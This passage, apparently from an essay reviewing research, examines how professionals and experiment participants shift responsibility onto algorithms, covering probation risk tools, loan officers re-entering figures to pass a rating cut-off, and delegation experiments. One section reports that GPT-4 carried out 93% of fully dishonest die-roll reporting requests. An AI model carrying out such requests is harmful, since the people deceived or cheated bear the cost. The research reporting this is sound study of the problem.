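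The attitude item is worth at most 2 points and the high category starts at 9, so her score can decide between medium and high only for clients whose other items add up to 7 or 8. It can decide between low and medium only for clients with 3 or 4. In general, an item worth up to *k* points can change the category only for clients whose other points fall short of a threshold by *k* or less. Anyone looking for adjusted inputs should therefore look near the thresholds.

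### Probation and court staff

Real tools have more items but the same mixture of records and opinion. The best known in Canadian corrections is the Level of Service Inventory, a family of more than ten related forms that guide decisions from sentencing to release. The forms combine static factors, which can't change, such as criminal history, with dynamic factors, which can, such as employment. An officer can copy static factors from a database, but dynamic factors often depend on an interview and how the officer interprets it.

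*Negotiated Risk* (Hannah-Moffat, Maurutto and Turnbull, 2009) used 71 interviews with criminal justice professionals to study how risk assessment tools had affected discretion in probation. The interviews suggested that staff negotiated their use of the tools, welcoming them in some respects and resisting them in others, and still considered experience and clinical knowledge central to good decisions. Some scholars had argued instead that the tools were deskilling staff or even eliminating their discretion.

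Staff said they used their discretion partly because they thought the assessments could discriminate, and they tried to soften the effect. For example, a form that adds points for unemployment will give higher scores to people from a group that employers turn away. To offset this, an officer could score the attitude item generously, override the total or recommend lighter supervision. The finding covers all these kinds of discretion, so it doesn't establish how often staff adjusted the inputs.

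Discretion can also introduce the bias it is supposed to remove. Hannah-Moffat and colleagues cite research suggesting that an offender's race or ethnicity influences which risk factors practitioners attribute to them. An officer who scores clients she finds sympathetic generously will score others less generously, and all the scores will look equally objective in the file.

Staff in US police departments and courts had reasons more to do with their own position. *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2021) combined fieldwork in a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court. Sarah Brayne had studied the Los Angeles police from 2013 to 2018 through interviews, ride-alongs and observation, according to the Impact of Social Sciences Blog's *Book Review* (2020). Stanford News (2017) reported that Angèle Christin had been studying three American courts and a French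 one since 2015, and had interviewed judges, defence lawyers and probation officers there.

In both settings, staff resented the algorithms because they feared losing their skills and being monitored more closely by managers. They resisted in two ways, which Brayne and Christin call footdragging and data obfuscation. Data obfuscation is closer to adjusting inputs, but it is broader, because someone worried about surveillance may want to obscure data about her own work, which needn't change any client's score.

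Their main conclusion is that predictive technologies move discretion to parts of the organisation where fewer people can see it and hold anyone to account. They call this displacing discretion, which is different from displacing responsibility but makes it easier. In the worked example, the agency that introduced the form to limit officers' discretion can still review their overrides, but the decision about this client happened earlier, when his officer chose a word for his attitude.

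Interviews and observation can show that staff adjust the inputs and why they think they do it. To measure the practice, a researcher needs the entries that staff tried and then replaced, which most systems don't keep.

### A bank that kept the deleted attempts

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) analysed 242,011 consumer loan applications that 5,634 loan officers at a European bank handled between May 2008 and June 2010. The officer typed in the customer's details, and the system returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). The system rejected any application rated worse than a cut-off, and the officer could not override the rejection.

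A loan officer could change the details of an application and ask for another rating. The bank's official records kept only the last attempt and deleted the others. A single risk management system archived every attempt, but the loan officers generally didn't know this and the bank had rarely used the archive. It contained 442,255 attempts, an average of 1.83 per application.

The officers had good reasons to try again. Their bonus could reach 25% of their fixed salary and depended on the volume and terms of their loans, with nothing deducted for defaults. Managers ranked them at least once a week. After the customer signed, another unit took over the loan and the officer was no longer responsible for its outcome.

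The paper reproduces the log of one application for €4,000, made on the afternoon of 4 May 2009, when the cut-off was 11:

| Time | Monthly income | Existing debts | Rating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 | €1,900 | €23,000 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:14:28 | €1,950 | €23,000 | 12 | System rejects |
| 4:15:00 | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Officer rejects |
| 4:15:31 | €1,950 | €19,000 | 12 | System rejects |
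| 4:16:23 | €1,950 | €10,000 | 11 | Loan accepted |

The officer may have been looking for the smallest change that would work. Berg and colleagues call the case particularly striking, so it isn't typical. But the bank's official records would have contained only the last row, which looks like that of an ordinary customer who barely passed.

### Corrections or manipulation

Repeated attempts could also be honest corrections, since people mistype figures and customers remember a second income. The best evidence against this as a full explanation comes from 1 January 2009, when the bank tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 because of the financial crisis but changed nothing else about the ratings or the bonuses. If officers were only correcting mistakes, the new cut-off should not have affected how many attempts they made. But for customers who first scored 12, which was a pass in December and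 a fail in January, the average number of attempts rose from 1.93 before the change to 2.76 afterwards. For customers who first scored 11, which was a pass in both periods, it rose only from 1.81 to 1.93.

When the changes altered the outcome, they also mostly turned a fail into a pass. About 16% of the applications that failed at the first attempt (roughly 5,600) had passed by the last, and 0.4% of those that passed at first (roughly 800) ended up failing. Honest corrections should have produced a more even split, especially as more customers started just above the cutoff than just below it.

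Officers worked mainly on the figures they could control. The rating combined five scores, which covered the customer's finances, age and similar characteristics, bank account, past loans and external credit record. The system turned them into a probability of default with the formula

*PD* = 1 / (1 + e^(*α* + *s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ + *s*₅))

where each *s* is one of the scores and *α* is a constant. For applications that failed at first, the financial score rose by an average of 0.188 between the first and last attempts, while the other four barely changed. Putting 0.188 into the formula lowers the odds of default by about 17%, at least on paper.

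Defaults didn't fall to match. After January 2009, 7.8% of loans that ended at the cut-off rating of 11 after one or two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 10.1% of those that took more attempts. Before the change, when the cut-off was 14, the figures for loans rated 14 were 7.1% and 12.1%. Loans with better ratings showed no consistent difference. Across all loans, after adjusting for other characteristics, about 1.6 extra attempts were associated with a default rate 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher, compared with an average rate of 2.5%.

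An officer might do something between honest correction and invention, rechecking only the applications that fail, looking for real mistakes, and stopping as soon as an application passes. She would never enter a figure she knew to be false, but she would catch the errors that hurt her customers and miss the ones that helped them. This would also produce one-sided changes and extra defaults.

Honest corrections don't explain everything in the log, though. Defaults were higher when the attempts came in quick succession, which leaves little time for checking. They were also higher when officers had reduced a customer's debts or costs, which they could do by leaving something out, whereas a higher income needed a document. If the later figures had been real corrections, the change in rating should have helped predict defaults, but Berg and colleagues found that only the first rating did.

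A researcher without the archive would have had to look for bunching, an unusual pile-up of customers just on the passing side of the cut-off. The 2013 paper tests for this only in first attempts and finds none, which makes sense if officers saw no need to adjust a figure before the system had rejected it. The estimate for the later period is close to zero but imprecise, with a standard error of about 11%, so some experienced officers could have known what would pass and typed it the first time, which even the archive would not reveal. More experienced officers did make loans that defaulted more often, which Berg and colleagues take as a sign that they had become better at manipulating the rating.

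### Self-interest, correction and help

At the bank, self-interest explains the pattern best. The final version of *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020) found that many officers manipulated the inputs, and that low performers did so more towards the end of the year. Customers' need for loans doesn't explain this, because it doesn't depend on how far an officer is behind her colleagues late in the year. The study estimated that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

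Still, an officer in January 2009 could have acted in good faith. Until the week before, the bank had been willing to lend to customers rated 12, and it had lowered the limit because of the economy, without learning anything new about them. She could have thought the new cut-off was too strict and believed she was helping a reliable customer. Her bonus also gave her a reason to get the loan approved, so we can't tell these motives apart from the log, and she may not have been able to either.

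An experiment with loan officers in India suggests how this could happen. Cole, Kanz and Klapper paid officers under different incentive schemes to assess real applications, and collected 14,675 decisions. Officers with strong incentives to approve loans gave applicants systematically better risk ratings. The researchers believe the incentives changed how officers perceived the risk. If that is right, a bonus can make a doubtful customer look safe to the officer entering the details, who will then feel that she is correcting the tool.

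The probation staff in *Negotiated Risk* earned no commission from low scores, so it is easier to believe that their concern about discrimination was sincere. But people who sincerely believe a tool is wrong can still make bad corrections. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 children's services practitioners about three decision tools in the United States and Britain. Nine combined the tool's advice with their own judgment, and seven of those nine showed signs of bias when they talked through invented cases.

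In one case, the tool rated a boy as low risk apart from poor school attendance, but staff had wrongly closed an almost identical case the week before. Several practitioners said they would be more cautious with the boy because of the earlier mistake. Their caution might reflect a sensible lesson about the tool, but some described it as worry. Two of Snow's four sites weren't yet using their tools in everyday work, so some of the findings describe what people expected to do. The study covers how staff weigh a tool's advice and doesn't show anyone changing an input.

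Adjustments can also hurt the client. *Risk analysis and the new practitioner* (2007), a small pilot study, raised the possibility that deskilled practitioners with too few resources inflate clients' risk levels and send them to unsuitable therapy programmes, so that some end up in custody needlessly. An officer afraid of blame has a motive to inflate the risk level, much as a judge has a motive to detain, because if a client she rated "resistant" commits a serious crime, she can point to the rating as evidence that she recognised the risk.

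A probation service could tell these motives apart fairly well if it saved every attempt, as the bank did. Officers who were correcting the tool would raise some scores and lower others, and their final scores would predict reoffending better than their first ones. Officers who wanted to help the person being assessed would mostly lower scores, and those protecting themselves would mostly raise them. The service would have to keep the archive secret, because officers who knew about it would probably adjust the inputs before entering them.

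### What the officers said about the score

The bank's records are some of the strongest evidence of retained control in these settings, but they don't include anything loan officers said. An officer who told a customer "the system rejected you" would usually have been right, because she couldn't override the system. She could influence the result only by entering figures she had no reason to believe, and declining to falsify an application doesn't make the rejection her decision.

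It would have been a very plain case of displacement if she had changed the debts, the customer had defaulted, and she had told her manager that the system approved the loan. The study doesn't record any such conversation. Another unit took over the loans, so perhaps nobody asked her about them.

Brayne and Christin document resistance to algorithms, not the use of algorithms as an excuse. In the settings they studied, as among the Dutch police, the people who praised the technology were often not the ones who worked around it. According to Stanford News, Christin wrote that managers and executives like to stress how "data-driven" their organisation is, while the actual uses are more complicated.

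Hannah-Moffat and colleagues come closest to finding professionals who both control a decision and attribute it to a tool. Their interviewees used their own discretion, and also liked the tools because their supposed objectivity made decisions "more defensible to the public". This looks like blame avoidance, since they knew the score hadn't settled the matter and valued it for how it would appear to others. But valuing the score as a defence is different from telling a client that it decided the case. A probation officer could say "I decided, and the assessment supports me", which accepts responsibility for the decision but overstates the support for it.

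How sincerely someone can attribute a decision to the score probably depends on what she did to the inputs. The officer in the invented example made one defensible choice between two words, and she may have forgotten her hesitation by the time she tells her client that he "came out as medium". The loan officer who typed €23,000, €10,000, €19,000 and then €10,000 again would have found it harder to believe that the system had produced the rating.

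## Experiments that restrict a worker's choices

In an experiment, researchers can set how much choice a person has and then ask how responsible that person feels. Nobody did this with the Kentucky judges or the bank's loan officers. Two recent experiments did it with volunteers who worked with software, and in both, the people with less choice felt less responsible. But people with less choice often are less responsible, so a low rating can be accurate, in which case it doesn't show displacement.

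### Hotel emails

Jolly, Dunlop and colleagues (2025), in *It's not my responsibility*, asked volunteers to play customer service officers at a fictional hotel that judged its staff on bookings and revenue. For each of 12 emails, the volunteers chose between two replies that supposedly came from an AI system called SmartAnswer. Eight of the emails were routine, such as a request to leave luggage before check-in. The other four gave the volunteer a chance to cheat the customer.

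In one of the emails, a hotel guest has used loyalty points that should have cut her bill to $160, but the hotel has charged her $300. The volunteer can promise to refund the $140, or can tell her that $300 was the price and that she can't have a refund even if her points have disappeared. Beforehand, 21 people rated how unethical the replies were on a scale from 1 to 4. All of them gave the refund a 1, while the refusal averaged 2.95. Most thought the refusal would improve the officer's performance figures. The measure of unethical behaviour was the number of times, out of four, that a volunteer chose the reply that cheated the customer.

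Before starting, volunteers read an email about SmartAnswer from the hotel's guest services manager. One version gave them plenty of freedom to decide how to answer customers, and the other gave them very little. Thirteen other people compared the two versions and rated this freedom at 4.2 out of 5 in the first and 2.0 in the second.

Study 1 had 276 volunteers, and those with little freedom chose unethical replies more often. The researchers had planned a sample large enough to detect a difference of about 50% between the groups, so they could easily have missed a much smaller difference.

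The lack of freedom may not have caused this. In the restrictive email, the manager also said it was in the volunteers' "best interests" to stick to SmartAnswer's replies. A volunteer could take that as a warning about her performance rating, and someone who cheats Maria for fear of a bad rating may still feel fully responsible for it. The researchers removed the phrase for Study 2.

The restriction came from the manager's written instructions, and volunteers in both groups could still have given the honest reply and promised Maria her money. That makes them more like the housing caseworker than the word "restrict" suggests. The instructions still matter somewhat, because a worker who follows a boss's policy can fairly share the responsibility with the boss.

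### A scale for displacement

Study 2 used a new measure of displacement. Its 256 volunteers rated how far various parties should be held responsible for the negative consequences of the volunteers' work, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). They rated themselves, three authorities connected with the task, and a customer who had sent an email. They gave these ratings first a quarter of the way through, before seeing any of the four dilemmas, and again at the end.

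Jolly and colleagues found that volunteers with the restrictive system felt less personally responsible for the negative consequences of their decisions. They also displaced responsibility onto an authority, which could be a person or the technology itself.

The early ratings are the most useful part of the design. Volunteers gave them before they had cheated anyone, so a low early rating can't be an excuse for a reply already sent. According to Bandura's theory, these ratings could also help explain the cheating that followed.

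The displacement score is harder to get right. The researchers first planned to average the final ratings for the three authorities. That would have measured how much responsibility volunteers gave to others, but not whether they had taken any off themselves. Two invented volunteers show the problem:

| | Own responsibility | Average for the authorities | Score as first planned | Authorities minus self |
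|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Volunteer B | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Volunteer A accepts full responsibility and thinks the authorities deserve it too. A gets the higher score under the original plan, even though sharing responsibility in this way isn't displacement. Subtracting each volunteer's rating of their own responsibility ranks the two volunteers correctly. The researchers changed their formula before publication, after discussing what would make most sense theoretically. Averaging over the three authorities also hides whether a volunteer assigned responsibility to a boss or to the software.

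Everyone in both studies used SmartAnswer, so the experiments compare a permissive version of the system with a restrictive one. A binder of approved replies might have produced the same result. The experiments seem to show that people feel less responsible when an employer takes away their discretion, but not that an algorithm has a greater effect than a rulebook.

### A drone with most of the buttons greyed out

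In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 participants supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. During each flight, a problem came up, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the video stopped to show six possible actions. An AI system had supposedly checked these for safety. Depending on the group, it left all six available or greyed out all but four, two or one. The participant had seven seconds to pick an available action or reject them all.

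In the first nine flights, the correct action was always among those available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would have at least one to rate. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", which asked about their own conduct rather than that of another operator or a fictional character. They rated similar statements about the system and its developer.

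Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those in the other three groups. Feelings of responsibility didn't differ among those three groups, even between participants with two actions and those with six.

The effect was large. Faas and colleagues used a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks everyone's ratings from lowest to highest and checks whether some groups rank higher than others. Dividing the test's result, *H*, by the number of participants minus one gives the share of the variation in ranks that goes with the group:

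98.87 / 273 ≈ 0.36

By the same calculation, the group accounts for 36% of the variation in how responsible participants felt, 21% in how much they felt they had caused the crash, and 7% in how much they felt they could have foreseen or understood it.

There is little sign that the one-action group displaced the responsibility it gave up onto the developer or the system. Ratings of the developer were much the same in every group, and the abstract reports no change for the system. The results do include a small difference in ratings of the system between the one-action and six-action groups (the group accounts for about 4% of the variation), but the paper doesn't make clear which group held the system more responsible. Perhaps the participants thought that nobody in their position could have done much.

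If the participants with only one available action felt powerless, they were right. They could press the button or reject it, and rejecting it offered no way to save the drone. Participants rejected all the actions in fewer than 2% of decisions. Those with six actions couldn't have prevented the last crash either, because all six led to it, but they didn't know this and felt responsible. On this reading, only the participants with six actions were wrong about how much control they had, and their mistake is close to the opposite of displacement.

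The one-action group also made better decisions than the others, since it had only the correct button available and could hardly fail in the first nine flights. Participants in the other groups had failed more often, and some may have been thinking of those failures when they rated their responsibility for "the crash".

### The feeling of having done it

The sense of agency is the feeling of causing something through one's own action. Psychologists can measure it by asking people, but people may report what they think they ought to feel. A less direct method asks them to estimate the time between a movement and its effect, which seems shorter when the movement is voluntary than when it is involuntary. Researchers call this intentional binding, and they treat a longer estimate as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

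Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both methods with 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory who had no particular expertise in controlling aircraft. They watched a simulated plane and changed its heading whenever another plane appeared on its path. The autopilot did a little more of the work in each condition:

| Condition | Who chooses the new heading | Who sets it | Who presses the button to carry it out |
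|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| 2 | Autopilot | Participant | Participant |
| 3 | Autopilot | Autopilot | Participant |
| 4 | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |

After each manoeuvre, participants estimated the delay between the command taking effect and the message reporting whether it had worked. The true delay was 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds. With each increase in automation, their estimates grew and their ratings of how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre fell. The effect on time estimates was absent at the shortest delay. In the fourth condition, participants had no button press to time from, so its estimates aren't quite comparable with the rest.

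In both conditions 1 and 3, nothing happened until the participant pressed the button, so she had the same power to stop the manoeuvre. She had less control over which manoeuvre it was in condition 3, so some of the drop in her rating was accurate. But her estimates still changed with how much she had done before the command, even though they always covered the time after it. Berberian and colleagues suggest that choosing between alternatives and planning an action help to produce the feeling of control.

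If they are right, felt control can fall while real control stays the same. An immigration officer who reads a recommendation and clicks "agree" could have disagreed, but she may have skipped weighing the alternatives, which would normally have made her feel that she was deciding. When she then says that the system decided, she may be sincerely reporting how it felt. However, this extrapolates a long way, from a two-second delay in a flight simulator to a decision about someone's liberty. Felt agency also doesn't always affect what people do. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study of self-driving cars in which people's sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control in an emergency.

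Research on human orders also suggests that the sense of agency can weaken in one person without passing to another. In *Only giving orders?* (2018), people who obeyed an order to act estimated longer gaps than people who chose freely, regardless of the commander's social status. The researchers had wondered whether the missing sense of agency moved to the commander, which they called "socially optimistic" because someone would still feel responsible. But commanders also had a weaker sense of agency than when they acted themselves, according to the review *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022).

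The same review describes an experiment in which participants' sense of agency was strongest when they had the most options, weaker with a medium number and weakest with only one. The drone experiment found no such gradual decline in felt responsibility. The number of options can't be the whole explanation. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020), every group had one available action under orders and two when choosing freely, but only civilians and senior cadets had a weaker sense of agency under orders.

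### When the person keeps the decision

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) studied a situation closer to that of a judge with a risk score. Military cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They worked without AI support, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The cadets made the decision every time, but they reported less responsibility when they worked with either AI than when they worked alone.

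That finding is the best experimental evidence here that people feel less responsible for decisions they still control, because the loss of options can't explain it. It doesn't prove displacement, though, because the AI's input influenced what the cadets decided in the morally difficult cases, and someone who takes advice may reasonably think the adviser shares the responsibility. A human adviser might have had the same effect.

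The implicit measure gave different results. Salatino and colleagues found that the cadets' implicit sense of agency rose in the morally challenging situations. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, from the University of East Anglia, an artificial partner reduced the control that people said they felt but increased their implicit sense of agency. Self-reports and the implicit measure probably capture different things. They agreed closely in Berberian's flight simulator, with an average correlation of −0.84, but evidently they don't agree on every task. A less likely reading is that people know at some level that they acted and then say otherwise, which would fit the self-exoneration explanation.

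By contrast, *Feelings of Culpability* (Malter, Kim and Metcalfe, 2020) found that people who acted on an authority's decision felt more responsible, guilty and regretful than people who chose the same action themselves. The researchers had expected them to feel less culpable. The result also held in a hypothetical case about programming a self-driving car. People who follow a bad instruction may blame themselves for not having refused.

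### Volunteers and professionals

Most of the professionals in the field studies, including Kentucky's judges and ICE's officers, had at least two options. The drone experiment suggests they would have felt about as responsible as someone with a free choice. Unless she was willing to falsify the application, the loan officer whose system had just rejected a customer was more like the participant who had only one button.

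The hotel experiment is less reassuring, because a manager's email made participants feel less responsible even though they could still choose the honest reply. Many professionals get similar emails, and pressure from superiors, like that on ICE's officers, may have more effect than the software on how responsible people feel.

But volunteers have much less at stake than professionals. The person answering Maria has no career in hotels and will never meet her. Professionals as proud of their judgment as the Pennsylvania judges may keep responsibility that a volunteer would give up for $6. On the other hand, professionals have more to lose from a bad decision, so they have more reason to look for an excuse.

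The experiments provide little evidence about blame avoidance. A volunteer filling in a questionnaire after a simulated crash faces no angry victim, newspaper or supervisor. She may want to look decent to the researchers but has little to fear from them. A low rating of her own responsibility is therefore more likely to reflect what she believes, or would like to believe, about herself.

### An experiment with full control

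To measure displacement among people who keep full control, researchers would have to hold the options constant and vary the source of the advice. Professionals could decide invented cases in which they can always choose either outcome. They would all see the same recommendation with the same stated accuracy, but some would be told that it came from an AI system, some that it came from an experienced colleague, and some that it was the usual decision in past cases. Any difference in how responsible the groups felt would be due to what they thought of the source. Comparing them with a group given no recommendation would show how much advice of any kind reduces that feeling.

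The researchers would need to check that participants knew they could refuse. They would also need to include good outcomes as well as bad ones, to see whether people name the AI equally often after both.

To separate self-exoneration from blame avoidance, researchers would have to ask the same participant to explain her decision twice, once in a private questionnaire and once to somebody who could criticise or penalise her for it. They would also have to vary the order of the two explanations, because people like to stay consistent with what they have just said.

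None of these experiments let participants change the inputs the way the housing caseworker did. Researchers could fairly easily let them edit a case and rerun the program, and save every attempt, as the bank's archive did. They could then compare what each participant did to the score with her own account of who decided.

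## Experiments on handing over dishonest and unpleasant tasks

People can also control a machine by setting its goal. A landlord who sets his pricing software to maximise revenue doesn't choose any particular tenant's rent, so he can tell a tenant, with some truth, that the software set it. But he chose the goal and could have chosen another. Like Kentucky's legislature and ICE's headquarters, he controls the scoring rule, although he does so through one setting and may never think about the consequences.

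*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can do it by setting a goal for an AI system than when they have to give it explicit instructions to cheat or do the cheating themselves.

### Reporting a die roll

The first study had 597 participants in the United States. Each saw the same ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported, whatever the die had shown. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. One group reported the numbers themselves. The other three groups gave instructions to a machine that reported for them.

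| Who reports, and how | To be honest, the participant | To cheat fully, the participant | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports each number as rolled | Reports 6 every time | About 95% |
| A machine with explicit rules | Sets "if 1, report 1" and so on up to 6 | Sets "report 6" for every number | About 75% |
| A machine that learns from examples | Picks examples in which the reports match the rolls | Picks examples in which every report is 6 | About 50% |
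| A machine with a goal dial | Turns the dial to "maximize accuracy" | Turns the dial to "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The machines were simple programs. Each of the dial's seven notches stood for a total between 35 and 60 cents, and the program changed randomly chosen rolls until they added up to that total.

Participants kept control in every group. Each could get honest reports by choosing the right settings, nobody told them to cheat, and the machine had no aims of its own. The machine that learned from examples varied a little at random, but when the researchers showed the examples to a separate group of people, the most common prediction of its behavior was correct. A participant who set the dial to profit gave a less specific instruction than one who wrote "if 1, report 6", but she had just as much control over whether the reports were true.

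### What vagueness adds

Köbis and colleagues' explanation for the results is that people give up some dishonest gains because they don't want to see themselves, or have others see them, as dishonest. Someone who writes explicit rules has to put the lie into words, while someone who uses the dial can ask for profit and leave the method to the machine. Nils Köbis said in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that people are more willing to cheat through machines "especially when they don't have to say it outright".

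The way the researchers counted cheats may exaggerate the difference. Only one of the dial's seven notches counted as honest, so a participant who chose the notch next to it was counted as a partial cheat. Someone turning the dial at random would have been honest 14% of the time, which is about the share the researchers found. But the participants can't have been turning it at random, because the press release's figures imply that more than a quarter of them turned the dial all the way to profit. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

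The possibility that participants thought they had permission is harder to rule out. The researchers had put "maximize profit" on the dial, and participants could reasonably assume they were allowed to use any setting offered. The researchers got similar results with the labels "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", but those still present profit as something participants may want. So it isn't clear whether people used the dial to hide the cheating from themselves or didn't regard it as cheating. Employees face the same ambiguity when their company gives them software with a built-in revenue target.

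Vagueness also can't explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% with explicit rules, a drop the researchers hadn't expected. Perhaps setting a false rule once feels less like lying than reporting one false number after another.

At the end, participants rated how guilty and how responsible they felt, how much control they thought they had, and how much they feared punishment. Their answers could have shown whether they had displaced responsibility onto the machine, but Köbis and colleagues could not clearly interpret those about moral emotions. The study therefore gives strong evidence of what people did with the control they kept, but almost none about whom they held responsible. If participants were making excuses, they were probably doing so for their own benefit, since they were strangers taking part online and nobody was going to reproach them.

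In a second study, 596 of the 801 participants could choose to use the machine or report the rolls themselves, and the rest had to report the rolls themselves. Köbis and colleagues predicted that more people would choose the machine when its instructions were vague, but about half chose it with each interface (53% with rules, 51% with examples and 50% with the dial). Those who chose it cheated about as often as the people in the first study who had no choice. If participants had been looking for an excuse, more of them should have chosen the machine when it had the dial. They seem to have used the excuse when they had it but not sought it out, at least when the most they could gain was 25 cents.

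### Instructions in plain words

People now mostly instruct AI systems in ordinary language, as they would an employee. In a third study, 390 participants each wrote two instructions for reporting die rolls, one for a person and one for a chatbot, and also reported some rolls themselves. Afterwards they said which numbers they had wanted each to report.

Participants said they asked for some cheating in about 25% of their instructions. That is close to the figure for explicit rules and far below the one for the dial, even though participants could make their written instructions as vague as they liked. The researchers found no evidence that participants asked the chatbot for more cheating than they asked of the person. Handing over the reports made people less honest in this task, but it didn't seem to matter whether a machine or a person received the instructions.

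Other people who read the instructions judged 40% of them dishonest, a higher share than the writers themselves reported. Some writers might have hinted at cheating and later denied it, which would fit self-exoneration. However, the language model GPT-4 classified 26% of the instructions as dishonest, almost the same as the writers' own figure, so the human readers may just have been too suspicious.

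A fourth study used taxes instead of dice. Its 695 participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. This time they asked the machine to be slightly more dishonest than the person. On average, they wanted the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and the person 85.0%. In both the die and tax tasks, 74% of participants said they would rather do the job themselves in future.

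The study also found that machines carried out dishonest instructions more often than people did. In the die task, GPT-4 complied with 93% of the fully dishonest requests and human helpers with 42%, even though the helpers earned more if they complied. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures don't describe current systems, but they still bear on who is in control. A person who asks an employee to cheat leaves the final decision to someone who may refuse. If a machine reliably follows instructions, its user has more control than that employer and less reason to say that somebody else decided.

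### What people already did with human helpers

Economists found much of this before anyone tested it with AI. In the three experiments in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), participants repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. Participants tended to hire the agents who gave away the least, according to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos et al., 2022).

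An employer can get dishonest work without asking for it by choosing an agent with a record of dishonesty, just as she can by giving a vague instruction. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, participants saw how various agents had reported earlier die rolls. They favoured dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

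Handing a decision over doesn't always make people more selfish. Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that delegating to artificial agents encouraged cooperation in a game where a group risks a shared loss.

The experiments so far did not measure how much other people blame someone, but Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured this in money in *Shifting the Blame*. They put students into groups of four with 20 points to divide. The first player could give everyone 5 points, or could take 9 for herself, give 9 to the second player and leave the other two with 1 each. She could also let the second player choose between those two divisions. In some versions, one of the other two could then spend a point to take away up to seven points from the rest of the group.

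When the first player chose the unfair division herself, she lost 4.27 points on average. When she handed over the choice and the second player chose the unfair division, she lost only 1.31 and the second player lost 3.96. First players evidently expected this, since 17% of them handed over the decision when nobody could punish them and 56% did when somebody could. When students played the game ten times, they handed over the decision more often in the later rounds.

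This is some of the best evidence for blame avoidance, because the two versions differed only in the threat of punishment. But a first player who handed over the choice did give up control, since the second player could choose the fair division and usually did. The others were therefore right to hold the first player less responsible for an unfair division. The same is not true of the participants with the goal dial, whose machine did only what they set it to do.

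Oexl and Grossman (2013) removed that justification. In their experiment, the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes, so the first player alone determined whether the result would be fair. She was still better off going through the intermediary, because the people who lost out punished her less than if she had chosen directly. They also punished the intermediary more, though he couldn't have helped them. She is in much the same position as the caseworker who picks an entry that will produce a refusal and lets the program issue it.

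Delegating to a machine may not deflect blame as well as delegating to a person. In another version of Bartling and Fischbacher's game, the first player could hand the decision to a computerised die that had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair division. If the die chose it, she lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 when she had chosen unfairly herself. Using the die deflected some of the blame, but much less than delegating to a second player did. The comparison with Stanford's hospital is imperfect, because a die uses no information about the case and the hospital faced a different audience when it blamed a formula.

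### Promotions and dismissals

Companies have long paid outsiders to take responsibility for unpopular decisions. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a consultancy that offered temporary executives who would make the difficult choices and then leave, so that the permanent leaders could start "untainted by any residual negative feelings". An algorithm that picks which staff to dismiss might serve the same purpose for less money.

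In *Blame the Machine?*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) tested whether people would use an algorithm that way. In 2018, they recruited 288 people in Germany, mostly graduate students and young professionals, with an average age of 28. Participants imagined that they were the chief information officer of a large company and had to predict how well ten software engineers would perform as consultants. Some read that the company would promote everyone who scored above a threshold, and others read that it would dismiss everyone who scored below one. All participants could make the predictions themselves or commit in advance to using an algorithm's predictions.

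Some participants first watched the algorithm make ten practice predictions and saw how far off it was. It missed by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, which was almost exactly as far off as the participants' own predictions. The number who chose the algorithm in each group was as follows:

| | Had not seen its mistakes | Had seen its mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Promotions** | 22 of 77 (29%) | 6 of 59 (10%) |
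| **Dismissals** | 25 of 81 (31%) | 13 of 71 (18%) |

Maasland and Weißmüller predicted that people would be more likely to hand over dismissals than promotions. The overall rates were 25% for dismissals and 21% for promotions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the researchers adjusted for participants' confidence in the algorithm and other characteristics, the estimated difference reversed direction but was still not statistically significant. Seeing the algorithm's mistakes had a clearer effect, roughly halving the share of participants who used it.

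Signs of blame avoidance appeared only when the researchers divided participants by how much they trusted the algorithm. Among those who trusted it more than human judgment and hadn't seen its mistakes, 68% handed over dismissals and 48% handed over promotions. Among those who had seen its mistakes, the figures were 47% and 23%. Participants who trusted both equally were also more likely to hand over dismissals than promotions (33% against 14%), but not if they had seen the algorithm at work. Those who trusted human judgment more than the algorithm rarely handed over either decision.

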